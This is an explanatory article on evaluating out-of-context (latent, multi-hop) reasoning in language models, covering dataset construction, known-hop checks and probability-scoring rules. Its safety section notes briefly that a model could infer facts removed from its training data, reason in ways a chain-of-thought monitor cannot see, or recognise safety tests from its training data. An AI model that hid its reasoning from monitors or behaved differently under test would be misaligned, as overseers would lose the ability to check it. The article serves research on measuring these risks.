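# Evaluation metrics for out-of-context reasoning in language models

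## What out-of-context reasoning is and how it is tested

In out-of-context reasoning, a language model draws a conclusion from things it learned in training, when neither the premises nor the reasoning steps appear in the prompt. Researchers have studied it under that name since 2023, often by teaching a model new facts and then testing it on what follows from them.

*Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) gives a simple example. An experimenter trains a model on the sentence "John Doe lives in Tokyo", then gives it the unfinished sentence "The people in the city John Doe is from speak" and measures the probability the model gives to the word "Japanese". The unfinished sentence does not mention Tokyo, and none of the new training sentences connects John Doe with a language. If "Japanese" is now more probable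 than Korean, French and other languages, the model probably combined the new sentence with a fact from its earlier training, that people in Tokyo speak Japanese.

The sentence about Tokyo is the *fact*, a statement on which the experimenter trains the model. It has two parts, a prompt ("John Doe lives in") and a continuation ("Tokyo"). The sentence about the language is an *implication*: it follows from the fact together with other knowledge, and the experimenter uses it only for testing. It splits in the same way, with "Japanese" as the continuation. (The logic is a little loose, since a person can live in Tokyo and come from Seoul. But the model has learned only one thing about this John Doe, and Tokyo is the sensible guess.)

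Completing the implication means answering a *two-hop question*, which requires combining two facts that share an entity. The first fact links John Doe to Tokyo, and the second links Tokyo to Japanese. Tokyo, the shared entity, is called the *bridge entity*. The question must refer to Tokyo only as "the city John Doe is from", because if the prompt named it, the model could answer using only knowledge from before the experiment.

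A model's ability to recall a fact is poor evidence that it can use the fact. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, trained three models of seven to eight billion parameters on changed facts, such as that a person is now a citizen of Japan, and then asked who the head of state of that person's country is. The models recalled the new facts 97 to 100 percent of the time but answered only about 30 percent of the two-hop questions correctly, although they knew most of the second hops. In 25 to 56 percent of their errors, they gave the bridge as the answer, for example "Japan" instead of a person. Shi's facts overwrite older ones, so the old country competes with the new one, a difficulty that doesn't arise with an invented John Doe.

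### Tokens, probabilities and fine-tuning

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To produce longer text, a program picks one token, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Each run from input to probabilities is a *forward pass*.

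These numbers are *conditional probabilities*, meaning that they hold for a continuation after one particular prompt. The usual notation is

P("Japanese" | "The people in the city John Doe is from speak")

where the upright bar reads "given". With another prompt, the same word gets another probability. And since every possible continuation has a probability, an experimenter can compare a few chosen ones without waiting for the model to write anything. Jurafsky and Martin show how to classify a sentence in this way: put "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" in the prompt and see whether "positive" or "negative" is the more probable next token. The John Doe test makes the same comparison over a list of languages.

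The probabilities depend on the model's *weights* (or parameters), the billions of adjustable numbers inside the network. During *pretraining*, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a trained model on a small, chosen set of texts, here a handful of sentences like "John Doe lives in Tokyo". As Jurafsky and Martin point out, prompting leaves the weights unchanged, so a sentence typed into a prompt has no effect once it is removed. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the test prompt can omit Tokyo.

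### With the facts in view, with written steps, and with neither

The short primer *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) uses the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. Swift was born in 1989, and Camilo José Cela won the prize that year.

If the prompt contains Swift's birth year and a list of laureates, the model has every premise and only needs to combine them. Without those premises, a model that is allowed to write before answering can write that Swift's birth year is 1989, then that the 1989 prize went to Cela, then the answer. Researchers call such written steps *chain-of-thought*. They help because the model reads its own output as it writes, so it can use the year it has already written to find the name.

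In the remaining case, the prompt contains no premises, and the model is instructed to answer immediately. The model replies with only Cela's name, and the year appears in neither the prompt nor the reply. Evans calls this out-of-context reasoning and presumes that the model combined the two facts within its forward pass.

Models have become better at answering multi-hop questions without written reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested models on questions built from facts they already know. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 percent of the two-hop questions and 34 percent of the three-hop ones, while the much older GPT-4 answered 9.7 and 3.9 percent. Gemini's scores come from prompts that add a count from 1 to 300 after the question. This filler carries no information but gives the model more tokens to compute over. Without it, Gemini's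 two-hop score was 46 percent. Tests without written reasoning can therefore use different set-ups, and a published score is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

A correct answer may not show reasoning, because the model could have memorized it. A web page might mention, for example, that Cela won in the year of Swift's birth. Evans thinks this is unlikely for the Swift question but concedes that often nobody knows for sure. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, used invented facts to remove most of this doubt. When both facts were invented and the model learned them from separate documents, it could recall each one and could usually answer if it wrote out the steps, but its immediate answers were no better than chance. When one fact was invented and the other was real knowledge from pretraining, models often succeeded. For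 example, after training on the sentence that Kevin's favorite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favorite programming language. The question about John Doe and Tokyo is also of this mixed kind.

In the talk *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans (2023) described two ways a model might do the unwritten reasoning, which can also occur together. The model may retrieve the premises one after another when it is asked the question, or it may have combined them during training, so that "John Doe" already leads to "Japanese" and one retrieval is enough. For the John Doe questions, Feng and colleagues found evidence of step-by-step retrieval in OLMo-7b, an open model with seven billion parameters. The weight changes that mattered most were in the early and middle layers, at the tokens of the person's name, and the components that turned the city into a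 language were in late layers, at the last token of the prompt.

### A broad definition and a narrow one

Evans uses the term "out-of-context reasoning" for cases where a model reaches a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning, but that reasoning does not appear in the context window (the text available to the model as it answers). Feng and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for cases where a pretrained model fine-tuned on a set of facts generalizes to their implications.

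The Taylor Swift question falls under only Evans's definition, because it involves no fine-tuning. The same is true of mental arithmetic, and Evans's examples include a multi-step sum that the model must solve without writing out intermediate steps, even though the prompt contains every number.

Feng and colleagues' definition includes cases that Evans might exclude. It does not require non-trivial reasoning, or any reasoning at all. If training on the Tokyo sentence makes "Japanese" more probable, the model has generalized. The definition also has a practical advantage because it specifies a cause. An experimenter can measure the model before and after fine-tuning and attribute the difference to the new facts. The Swift question does not allow this comparison because there is no "before" state to measure.

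For a test like the John Doe one, the workable definition combines elements of both. The conclusion must require reasoning, and the prompt must contain neither the premises nor the steps. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use a looser definition, in which out-of-context reasoning means deducing implications by associating concepts, including concepts with no causal link. This definition also covers false conclusions, and from experiments on five models, Huang and colleagues attribute both correct generalization and hallucination to this one mechanism.

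### Deductive and inductive cases

The John Doe and Taylor Swift questions are *deductive* because each answer follows from a few premises that appear explicitly in the training text.

In an *inductive* case, no training document states the key fact, so the model has to infer it from many observations. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained a model on distances between an unnamed city and known ones, and the model identified the city as Paris. Evans lists another example, in which a model fine-tuned on risky financial choices describes itself as risk-loving, even though the training texts never mention risk.

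The distinction affects how easily a tester can diagnose a failure. In the John Doe example, the experimenter can identify the sentence that carries the new information and check that the model learned it before asking about the language. If the model passes this check but gets the language wrong, it failed to use the fact. An inductive task has no such sentence because the evidence is spread over the whole training set, so it is harder to tell why the model failed.

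In *abductive* cases, which *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) treats separately, the model must infer an explanation from its consequences. For example, a model that had learned where John Doe lives might give his name a higher probability when given a prompt about an unnamed man whose neighbors all speak Japanese. The prompt need not contain the name, whereas a deductive question needs some keyword that leads back to the fact.

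### Why safety researchers measure it

One reason is that developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of models by removing it from the training data. Most frontier labs do some filtering for safety, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). Filters look for explicit content. The one in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which targets knowledge related to biological threats, passes a document without further inspection unless it contains more than two terms from a blocklist, and about 92 percent of the pretraining documents pass at that stage. Harmless-looking documents can still hold scattered evidence, from which a model that is good at out-of-context reasoning might infer the fact that the developers removed. The other reason is that a person or a second model can monitor chain-of-thought and step in when a dangerous plan appears in it, but cannot read reasoning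 that the model never writes down. Balesni and colleagues write that if models could not manage even two hops without writing, that would be evidence that the much longer reasoning behind serious harm must also show up in text. A model might also recognize a safety test from descriptions of it in the training data. That possibility led Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) to propose measuring out-of-context reasoning in *Taken out of context*.

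### The steps of the test

Feng and colleagues run the John Doe test with twenty invented people and twenty real cities, each with its own language. In order, the work is this:

1. Pair the people with the cities at random and write each pair as a fact, split into a prompt and its continuation.
2. Write an implication for each fact that depends on the city without naming it, and keep every implication out of the training text.
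3. Collect the continuations of all the implications into one list of candidates, in this case the twenty languages.
4. Fine-tune the model on the facts alone.
5. Check that the model learned the facts, by giving it each fact's prompt and seeing whether the right city comes first among the twenty.
6. Give the model the prompt of each implication and compute the conditional probability of every candidate.
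7. Sort the candidates from most to least probable and note the position of the right one, its *rank*, counting from 0.
8. Average the ranks over all the implications to get the *mean rank*, which is 0 when every answer comes first and about 9.5 when the order of the twenty candidates is random.
9. Compare the result with the mean rank of the same model before fine-tuning.

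## Choosing the facts, the test questions and the candidates

### Two datasets from one table of cities

Feng and colleagues ran the test on two datasets, FIRST-HOP (the John Doe test) and SECOND-HOP, and built both from the same twenty names and twenty cities. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced the names (Grace Miller, Ethan Parker and so on) and the cities, each with a language and a landmark. Tokyo, for example, comes with Japanese and the Senso-ji Temple. If the random pairing gives Tokyo to Grace Miller, the items look like this, with a slash between prompt and continuation:

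| | FIRST-HOP | SECOND-HOP |
|---|---|---|
| Fact, for training | "Grace Miller lives in" / "Tokyo" | "The mayor of Tokyo is" / "Grace Miller" |
| Implication, for testing | "The people in the city Grace Miller is from speak" / "Japanese" | "The mayor of the city that contains Senso-ji Temple is" / "Grace Miller" |
| First hop | Grace Miller → Tokyo (new) | Senso-ji Temple → Tokyo (known) |
| Second hop | Tokyo → Japanese (known) | Tokyo → Grace Miller (new) |
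| Candidates | the 20 languages | the 20 names |

Each dataset's name gives the position of the new fact. In FIRST-HOP, the model starts from the new fact and finishes with something it already knew. In SECOND-HOP, it starts from something it already knew (the location of the temple) and needs the new fact to finish. A model can succeed on one dataset and fail on the other. When Feng and colleagues froze certain layers during fine-tuning, scores collapsed on one dataset but not on the other.

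Each candidate is the continuation of one implication, so it is the right answer to one question and a wrong answer to the other nineteen. The FIRST-HOP training sentences contain no language names, so fine-tuning never directly trains the model to produce "Japanese". In SECOND-HOP, by contrast, the candidates are the names that the model learned to produce after "The mayor of". All twenty become more probable in such a sentence, whether or not the model has learned where the temple is. Ranking the candidates against each other removes most of this effect, because a rise shared by all twenty does not change their order.

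The direction of the fact matters too. "The mayor of Tokyo is Grace Miller" trains the model to go from the city to the person, as the SECOND-HOP question requires. If the training sentence were "Grace Miller is the mayor of Tokyo", the model would have to reverse the fact, which models often can't do. Researchers call this failure the *reversal curse*, and Feng and colleagues cite it as a case where models do not generalize to a fact's implications. A tester who writes the fact the wrong way round may mistake the reversal curse for a failure of two-hop reasoning.

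### Invented people, random pairs, distinct answers

Questions about invented people take much less checking than questions about real people, because a model may already associate a real person with the answer and skip the reasoning. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "the United States" simply because the two names often occur in the same texts. They checked an earlier dataset of questions about celebrities and found that the person and the answer appeared together in a public training corpus for 85 percent of the questions. To find questions about real people without this problem, they searched about 4.8 billion documents, and they still could not guarantee that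 every model's training data was free of such overlaps.

Some of the names Feng and colleagues use, however, also belong to real people. There must be many real Grace Millers, and Henry Morgan was a famous seventeenth-century privateer. All twenty names also sound English, so a model might lean towards London and "English" for everyone. Random pairing keeps this from inflating the result, since a lean towards London helps with the one person placed there and hurts with the other nineteen. If the experimenter had placed an invented Hiroshi Tanaka in Tokyo, the model could have guessed "Japanese" from the name. Before fine-tuning, the mean ranks of the implications were 9.25 in FIRST-HOP and 9.50 in SECOND-HOP, against 9.5 for a random order, so the model could infer almost nothing from the names.

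Using each answer once has a similar purpose. If a model ignores the person and puts the languages in the same order every time, the right answers take each position from 0 to 19 exactly once, and the mean rank is 9.5. If half of the people lived in French-speaking cities, a model that always favored French would appear to have learned something. The section on averaging covers such unbalanced lists.

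The candidates should also differ in their first tokens, because many tests score only the first token of each candidate and would give the same score to two that share it. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) renamed two entries in a list of world regions, calling New Guinea "Papua" and the South American rainforest "Amazonia", because they would otherwise have shared first tokens with New Zealand and South Africa. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, differ between models, so a list that works for one model may fail for another. For a list of animal names used with eleven models, Mehri and Schütze required distinct first tokens under each of nine tokenizers, which cut the list from 243 names to 185. Lucas Foster and Owen Foster can share a surname in Feng and colleagues' list because their names begin with different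 tokens.

### Problems in the items

The mismatch between "lives in" in the FIRST-HOP facts and "is from" in the questions is the same for all twenty people, so it doesn't favor any candidate, but it could worsen every rank. Feng and colleagues' explanation of the task uses a better wording, "the city in which John Doe lives", which matches the facts. The mismatch seems to have done no harm in their main experiment, where OLMo-7b reached a mean rank of 0.00 on the FIRST-HOP implications. A tester with a worse result should try the matched wording before concluding that the model can't reason. Some change of wording between training and testing is useful, because it tests whether the model has learned more than a string of words, but the change should preserve the meaning.

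Nairobi is a more awkward case. Its answer is Swahili, but Kenya's other official language, English, is also on the list as the answer for London. A model that ranks English first and Swahili second has given a defensible completion, but it receives a rank of 1. Over twenty items, this adds 0.05 to the mean rank, which is negligible when the mean is 5 but half of the total when it is 0.10.

A second correct answer can push the expected answer down a place only if it is on the candidate list. Many people in Mumbai speak Hindi, but it is not a candidate, so it cannot push Marathi down as English can. Words outside the list may still matter indirectly. A model that has learned which language people speak in Beijing may put most of its probability on "Chinese", which leaves less for the listed answer, "Mandarin". The same could happen with "Farsi" and "Persian" for Tehran.

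Dataset builders have known for some time that a question can have several correct answers. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) gives an example from LAMA, an older test of factual knowledge, in which "Poland" is the only accepted answer for a country that borders Germany and "Denmark" is marked wrong. The BEAR dataset allows one correct answer per item and leaves out relations that change over time, such as where a person lives. Such a relation is harmless for an invented resident of Tokyo, because the training sentence states where they live, but the fact the model already knows in a two-hop question should be stable. In a dataset that maps towns to the official language of their country, Mehri and Schütze kept only countries with exactly one official language. This rule alone removed 107 of their 300 towns, and it would also remove Nairobi, because Kenya has more than one.

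Some landmarks in SECOND-HOP make its questions easier or harder than intended. The question about N Seoul Tower contains the name of the bridge entity, so the model can match "Seoul" with the training sentence about the mayor of Seoul without knowing where the tower stands. Other landmarks make the question harder. The Great Pyramid of Giza is in a separate city across the Nile from Cairo. The Ho Chi Minh Mausoleum is in Hanoi, though its name suggests Ho Chi Minh City. Many Spanish towns have a Plaza Mayor, so Madrid is the obvious choice only because of the candidate list.

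Software can catch the revealing names. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) built the chains of facts in *ImplicitHop* from Wikidata, a public database, and rejected any chain in which an entity's name contains the name of a later one. Wiland and colleagues compared tokens and spelling to remove items like the Apple Watch, whose name contains its manufacturer. Neither method would catch the pyramid, so someone also has to read the items.

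The new facts about mayors contradict what the model learned in pretraining, because real cities already have mayors (or, in Tokyo's case, a governor). The real mayors are not among the candidates, so they can't take up positions in the ranking, but the old knowledge may still interfere with learning. Mehri and Schütze avoid such conflicts by placing their new facts in an imaginary novel.

These flaws affect a handful of items, and some make the test easier while others make it harder, so they don't overturn what Feng and colleagues found. But they matter when comparing two models whose mean ranks differ by a few tenths. Publishing each item's rank along with the mean would show whether Nairobi or Seoul accounts for the gap.

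### Does the model know the other hop?

The standard procedure checks only that the model learned the new fact. The known one needs a check as well, ideally before any fine-tuning.

For FIRST-HOP, the tester gives the model, before fine-tuning, a prompt such as "The people in the city of Tokyo speak" and ranks the same 20 languages. For SECOND-HOP, the prompt is "The city that contains Senso-ji Temple is", and the candidates are the 20 cities. The correct candidate should rank first every time. If it doesn't, the tester should repair or replace the item. The check also exposes ambiguous answers. If English ranks above Swahili when the prompt names Nairobi, an error on the two-hop question is little evidence of poor reasoning. The check is worth repeating after fine-tuning, because training on new facts can make the model forget old ones.

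Results from Balesni and colleagues show how much this can matter. They tested Llama 3 8B Instruct on two-hop questions that combine one invented fact with one real one, using 17 datasets modeled on Feng and colleagues' set-up. The model recalled more than 99 percent of the invented facts, but it correctly answered only about 65 percent of the questions about the real ones and about 20 percent of the two-hop questions. For about a third of the two-hop questions, it apparently lacked one of the facts, so the 20 percent figure may understate how often it combines facts it knows. Even if every correct two-hop answer came from the remaining questions, the success rate there would be only roughly 31 percent.

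In tests on real-world facts, both Balesni and colleagues and Yang and colleagues therefore count only the questions for which a model gives both single facts correctly. This makes models harder to compare, because each is scored on its own set of questions, and a model that can recall only famous facts gets an easier set. Yang and colleagues so compare models on the questions for which all of them give both single facts correctly.

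The type of bridge entity also matters. Among questions whose individual facts it knew, GPT-4o answered 84.5 percent correctly when the bridge was a country but only 5.7 percent when it was a year. Feng and colleagues use only cities as bridges, so Balesni and colleagues advise caution about those results. Results from a dataset with one type of bridge may not hold for other types.

### Why recall is not enough

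Even if the model passes both checks, it may fail the two-hop question because of how it stores the known fact.

Detkov and colleagues kept a chain for a given model only if the model could answer a separate question about each fact in it. Even so, the three large open models DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron correctly answered 37 to 64 percent of the two-hop questions from memory. They answered all of the questions correctly when the prompt contained the facts, under invented names and mixed with 16 irrelevant chains.

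In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism for such failures. They trained a small network from scratch on artificial symbols. It learned a large set of single facts, along with two-hop examples built from only some of them. It could then answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had been used in the two-hop training, but its answers stayed near chance if it had seen that fact only on its own, even though it could recall the fact.

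Their explanation is that the network learns to look up single facts in its lower layers, while the upper layers only pass the answer on to the output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge entity, so the upper layers have to look up the second fact, which they never learned to do. When Zhang and colleagues gave the upper layers extra training on those single facts, presented as internal states instead of words, the network did much better. A model with ordinary pretraining has probably been trained on the link between Tokyo and Japanese in many kinds of sentence, so its failures may be less clear-cut.

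Mehri and Schütze studied the same gap between recalling and using a fact in real models. They call a fact *active* if it supports learning beyond its own recall, and *inert* if the model can state it but can't build on it in a given task. To tell the two apart, they used relabeling to make new facts that depend on old ones in a controlled way.

The test starts from a relation that the model already knows, such as which continent a place is in. Each continent is assigned a random animal, such as crab for Europe and zebra for Asia, so the new relation maps Paris to crab and Tokyo to zebra. The model is trained on some of the places, in sentences like "The emblem of Italy shows the crab", but never sees the rule or any mention of continents. It is then asked about a place that was absent from those sentences, such as Munich. If it answers "crab", it has used its knowledge that Munich is in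 Europe.

The design helps rule out rival explanations for the results. Training uses four sentence templates, and a fifth, about a medallion instead of an emblem, is reserved for the test. The animal names must be common words, and no animal on the list may be a kind of another, so each question has one correct label. After 20 passes through the training data, all the models had an accuracy of 1.00 on the training subjects for every relation, so a failure to learn the training facts can't explain a wrong answer about Munich.

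Mehri and Schütze did this for 70 relations and eleven open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and compared three measurements:

- Recall is how often the original model picks the correct answer in the old relation, for example "Europe" after "Paris is located in".
- Generalization is how often the fine-tuned model picks the correct label for subjects absent from the training, under the fifth template.
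- Linear readability, which they call *Pre-linearity*, is how well a very simple classifier can find the old answer in the original model's internal state at the word "Paris". The classifier reduces the state to 16 numbers, gives each continent a weighted sum of them plus a constant, and picks the highest. The final figure is its accuracy on subjects it was not fitted to, minus the accuracy of always guessing the most frequent answer.

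Across the 70 relations, the correlation between linear readability and generalization was 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the model, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation between recall and generalization was 0.63 to 0.74. Squaring these correlations shows that readability statistically accounts for 76 to 85 percent of the variation in generalization between relations, and recall for 40 to 55 percent. The correlation with readability was still 0.70 to 0.82 after Mehri and Schütze controlled simultaneously for recall, the number of answers, the number of training subjects and how often the subjects occur in a large training corpus. On one model, they also replaced the animals with words from thirteen other categories, such as artifacts, and the correlation stayed between 0.91 and 0.93.

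The errors are also decent evidence that fine-tuning builds on whatever information the classifier uses, although most of them have other causes. When a fine-tuned model gave the wrong animal, Mehri and Schütze translated it back into the continent it stood for and checked whether that continent was among the classifier's top three answers, and whether it was among the original model's top three. It was in the classifier's top three for 21.5 percent of the errors, compared with 8.8 percent when they shuffled the wrong answers among the subjects. It was in the original model's top three for 11.5 percent, compared with 7.3 percent after shuffling.

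It is uncertain how much of this carries over to Grace Miller. In the relabeling task, the model has to discover from examples that European places share an animal. The FIRST-HOP answer follows from one new sentence and one known fact, a type of inference that Mehri and Schütze treat separately as entailment. They also did not test whether making a relation more readable improves generalization, so the link may not be causal. Recall still correlates with generalization at 0.40 to 0.58 when readability is held constant.

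A perfect score on the known hop therefore does not show why a model fails the implication. The model may be poor at out-of-context reasoning in general, or the link from cities to languages may be inert in this model. Testing several relations helps to tell these apart. A tester with access to the model's internal states can also measure readability, but the twenty cities alone are not enough, because Mehri and Schütze needed at least five subjects for every answer and FIRST-HOP has only one city per language.

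### A checklist for the dataset

Before fine-tuning:

- Search for each invented name, and replace any that belongs to someone well known.
- Pair people and answers at random, record the draw, and repeat the experiment with at least one other draw.
- Write each fact in the direction that the question needs, and use a relation with the same meaning in both.
- Look for the bridge entity, or part of its name, in every test question.
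- Go through the whole candidate list for every question and ask whether a knowledgeable person could defend a second answer. If so, change the item or remove the competing candidate along with its own item.
- Use each answer once, under the name that the model itself prefers ("Chinese" or "Mandarin").
- Run the candidates through the tokenizer of every model in the study and confirm that their first tokens differ.
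- Rank the candidates for the known hop alone, and keep the items where the right one comes first. When comparing models, keep the items that all of them pass.
- Rank the candidates for the implications too. A mean far below (N-1)/2 at this stage means that something gives the answers away.
- Include more than one type of bridge entity, or limit the conclusion to the type tested.

After fine-tuning:

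- Check both hops again, separately.
- Publish the templates, the pairs, the candidates and the rank of every item.

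## Scoring each candidate by its probability

To rank candidates, a tester needs one score for each, but a model gives probabilities only for single tokens. A tokenizer may split "Amharic" into three tokens, so the tester has to decide how to combine their probabilities, and that decision can change which candidate ranks first.

### From tokens to a whole candidate

Write x for the prompt and a for a candidate made of the tokens a₁ to aₙ. By the chain rule of probability,

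P(a | x) = P(a₁ | x) × P(a₂ | x, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | x, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token, given the prompt and the candidate's earlier tokens. If the pieces are "Am", "har" and "ic", the tester multiplies the probability of "Am" after "speak" by that of "har" after "speak Am" and that of "ic" after "speak Amhar". Software usually adds natural logarithms instead, because a long product of small numbers can become too small for a computer to store:

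log P(a | x) = log P(a₁ | x) + log P(a₂ | x, a₁) + … + log P(aₙ | x, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

The logarithm of a probability is zero or negative, but it rises whenever the probability rises, so ranking the candidates by either one gives the same order.

To score a candidate, the tester appends it to the prompt, runs the model on the combined text and records the probability of each candidate token. This is called *teacher forcing*. Scoring whole candidates for FIRST-HOP takes 400 runs, twenty for each of the twenty prompts. Scoring only first tokens takes one run per prompt, or twenty in total, because the probabilities after "speak" cover every candidate's first token. Masked models such as BERT, which fill in blanks using the words on both sides, do not supply the token probabilities that this method needs, so Samuel (2024) used an approximate score for them in *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners*.

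### Four rules and an example

Four scoring rules are in common use:

- The *summed log-probability* is log P(a | x), the quantity above.
- The *average per token* is log P(a | x) / n.
- The *first-token score* is log P(a₁ | x), which ignores the rest of the candidate.
- The *gain over a neutral prompt* is log P(a | x) − log P(a | u), where u is a short prompt without the question, such as "Answer:".

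Suppose candidate A is a single token with a probability of 0.04. Candidate B has three tokens with probabilities of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.0225. After the neutral prompt, A's probability is also 0.04, and B's is 0.0025.

| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | −3.22 | −3.79 | A |
| Average per token | −3.22 | −1.26 | B |
| First token | −3.22 | −3.00 | B |
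| Gain over neutral prompt | 0.00 | 2.20 | B |

A has the higher sum because the model is more likely to write A than B. B has the higher average because its second and third tokens are easy to predict after the first. B also scores slightly higher on the first token, 0.05 to 0.04. It scores higher on the gain too, because adding the question made B nine times as probable and left A's probability unchanged.

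If B is the right answer, its rank is 1 under the sum and 0, the better rank, under the other three rules. The sum gives the better rank if A is the right answer, so no rule always ranks the right answer better than the others do.

### When each rule fails

The summed log-probability measures how likely the model is to continue with a candidate's exact wording. It is a poor guide to what the model knows if the candidates differ a lot in length or in how common they are. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) warn in *OLMES*, a standard for evaluating language models, that it can heavily favor short answers. Length often has little effect when the candidates are single words. For example, "ic" is nearly certain after "Amhar", so the extra token barely lowers the sum. For a list of languages, how common each word is matters more than its length, because "English" is likely after almost any sentence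 about what people speak.

Averaging log probability per token removes the penalty on length but can overcompensate. If two languages each have a probability of 0.01, but one is written as a single token and the other as three, their averages are −4.61 and −1.54. The second language then scores the same as a single-token language with a probability of 0.22. The ranking therefore depends on how the tokenizer splits the words, so it may change between models for that reason alone.

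Dividing by the number of bytes or characters instead makes the divisor independent of the tokenizer, as *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) explains, but it favors long spellings. Suppose B in the example is "Amharic", which has seven letters. If A is "Thai", B scores higher per character, with −0.54 to A's −0.80. If A is "Indonesian", A scores higher, with −0.32 to B's −0.54, although no probability has changed. Dividing also doesn't reliably make scores independent of length. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) reports that on HellaSwag, a benchmark about choosing the right ending for a passage, both the average per token and the score per byte still correlated with answer length.

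The first-token score works only if no two candidates share a first token. Even then, a candidate's first token can also begin words that are not on the list. "Am" might lead to "American" as well as "Amharic". In the worked example, B's first token has a probability of 0.05, but B as a whole has less than half that probability, because the model often continues with something else. Feng and colleagues define the rank by the probability of the whole continuation, and use the first token's log-probability to find which parts of the network matter.

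Scoring a candidate by its gain over a neutral prompt addresses the problem described in *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021), in which different wordings of the same answer compete for probability. Asked what someone should use to submerge himself in water, a model may put much of its probability on "bathtub". If the list offers "whirlpool bath" and "puddle", the correct answer, "whirlpool bath", can score lower than "puddle" because "bathtub" takes probability from it. Subtracting the score after a neutral prompt helps if the competing wordings divide the probability in the same way there. For example, if the model writes "Farsi" twice as often as "Persian" in every context, "Persian" gets a third of their combined probability under both prompts, and the subtraction cancels the reduction.

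Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that the correction makes the gain artificially low for an answer that fits many questions, because such an answer is probable after the neutral prompt too. In FIRST-HOP this would lower the score for the person who lives in London. The result also depends on the neutral prompt. Holtzman and colleagues found that estimates of a candidate's probability without context vary wildly, so they used a neutral prompt that sets up the same kind of answer, such as "because" for a question about causes.

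### How the rules compare on benchmarks

Holtzman and colleagues compared the rules on 13 multiple-choice datasets, using GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The gain gave the best or joint best accuracy on 62 to 87 percent of the datasets, depending on the model. The largest GPT-3 had these accuracies, in percent, on four of them:

| Dataset | Sum | Average per token | Gain |
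|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| ARC Easy | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |

The same model can score much better or worse on a task depending on the scoring formula. Holtzman and colleagues suggest reasons why the gain does badly on two datasets. In HellaSwag, a language model wrote the wrong endings, and many are odd even without the context, so dividing out an ending's plausibility on its own removes useful evidence. In ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, many right answers are stock phrases that are probable under any prompt.

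Gu and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 15 base models, which are pretrained but not further trained to follow instructions. The gain was the best rule for all 15 on OpenBookQA, and the score per character was best for all 15 on HellaSwag. They recommended the gain for three of their ten tasks, the score per character for five and the plain sum for two. Later results are also mixed. In *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a set of Italian tests, dividing by bytes unexpectedly lowered most models' results on some tasks where the answers differed only slightly in length.

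A poor choice of rule can also change which model appears better. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, ranked six Norwegian models under two reasonable set-ups and got largely opposite orders, with a rank correlation of −0.6. The set-ups differed in five choices, including length correction, so it is unclear how much the scoring rule contributed to the reversal.

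For FIRST-HOP, the benchmark results give some support for using the gain, because the candidates are ordinary words that differ in how common they are and the prompt does not list them. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that when the prompt did not list the candidates, the gain improved accuracy for all six models they tested. But the test is defined in terms of conditional probability, which the sum measures, and published ranks are easier to compare if everyone reports the sum. It is sensible to rank by the sum, give the ranks by gain beside it, and fix both choices before looking at any results. There is little reason to use the average per token for one-word answers.

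A suitable neutral prompt would be "The people in the city speak" for FIRST-HOP and "The mayor of the city is" for SECOND-HOP. The tester should run these prompts on the fine-tuned model, because training on the SECOND-HOP facts may raise the probability of some names more than others, and neutral scores from the original model would not reflect this.

Scoring the same candidate after different prompts removes the differences between candidates. Holtzman and colleagues did this with COPA, a dataset of causes and effects, by reversing each item so that the model scored the same sentence after two different openings. The sum, the average and the gain necessarily agreed on every item because the scored text was the same. FIRST-HOP allows the same check without rewriting, by comparing the probability of "Japanese" after each of the twenty prompts to see whether it is highest for the person who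 lives in Tokyo. If that person ranks high but "Japanese" ranks low among the languages, the model has probably used the fact, with a general preference for other languages hiding it.

### Spaces, shared tokens and spelling variants

Most tokenizers attach the space before a word to that word, so " Japanese" and "Japanese" are different tokens. The prompt should normally end at "speak", and the candidate should begin with the space. If the prompt ends in a space, the model has to continue from a sequence that was rare in its pretraining data.

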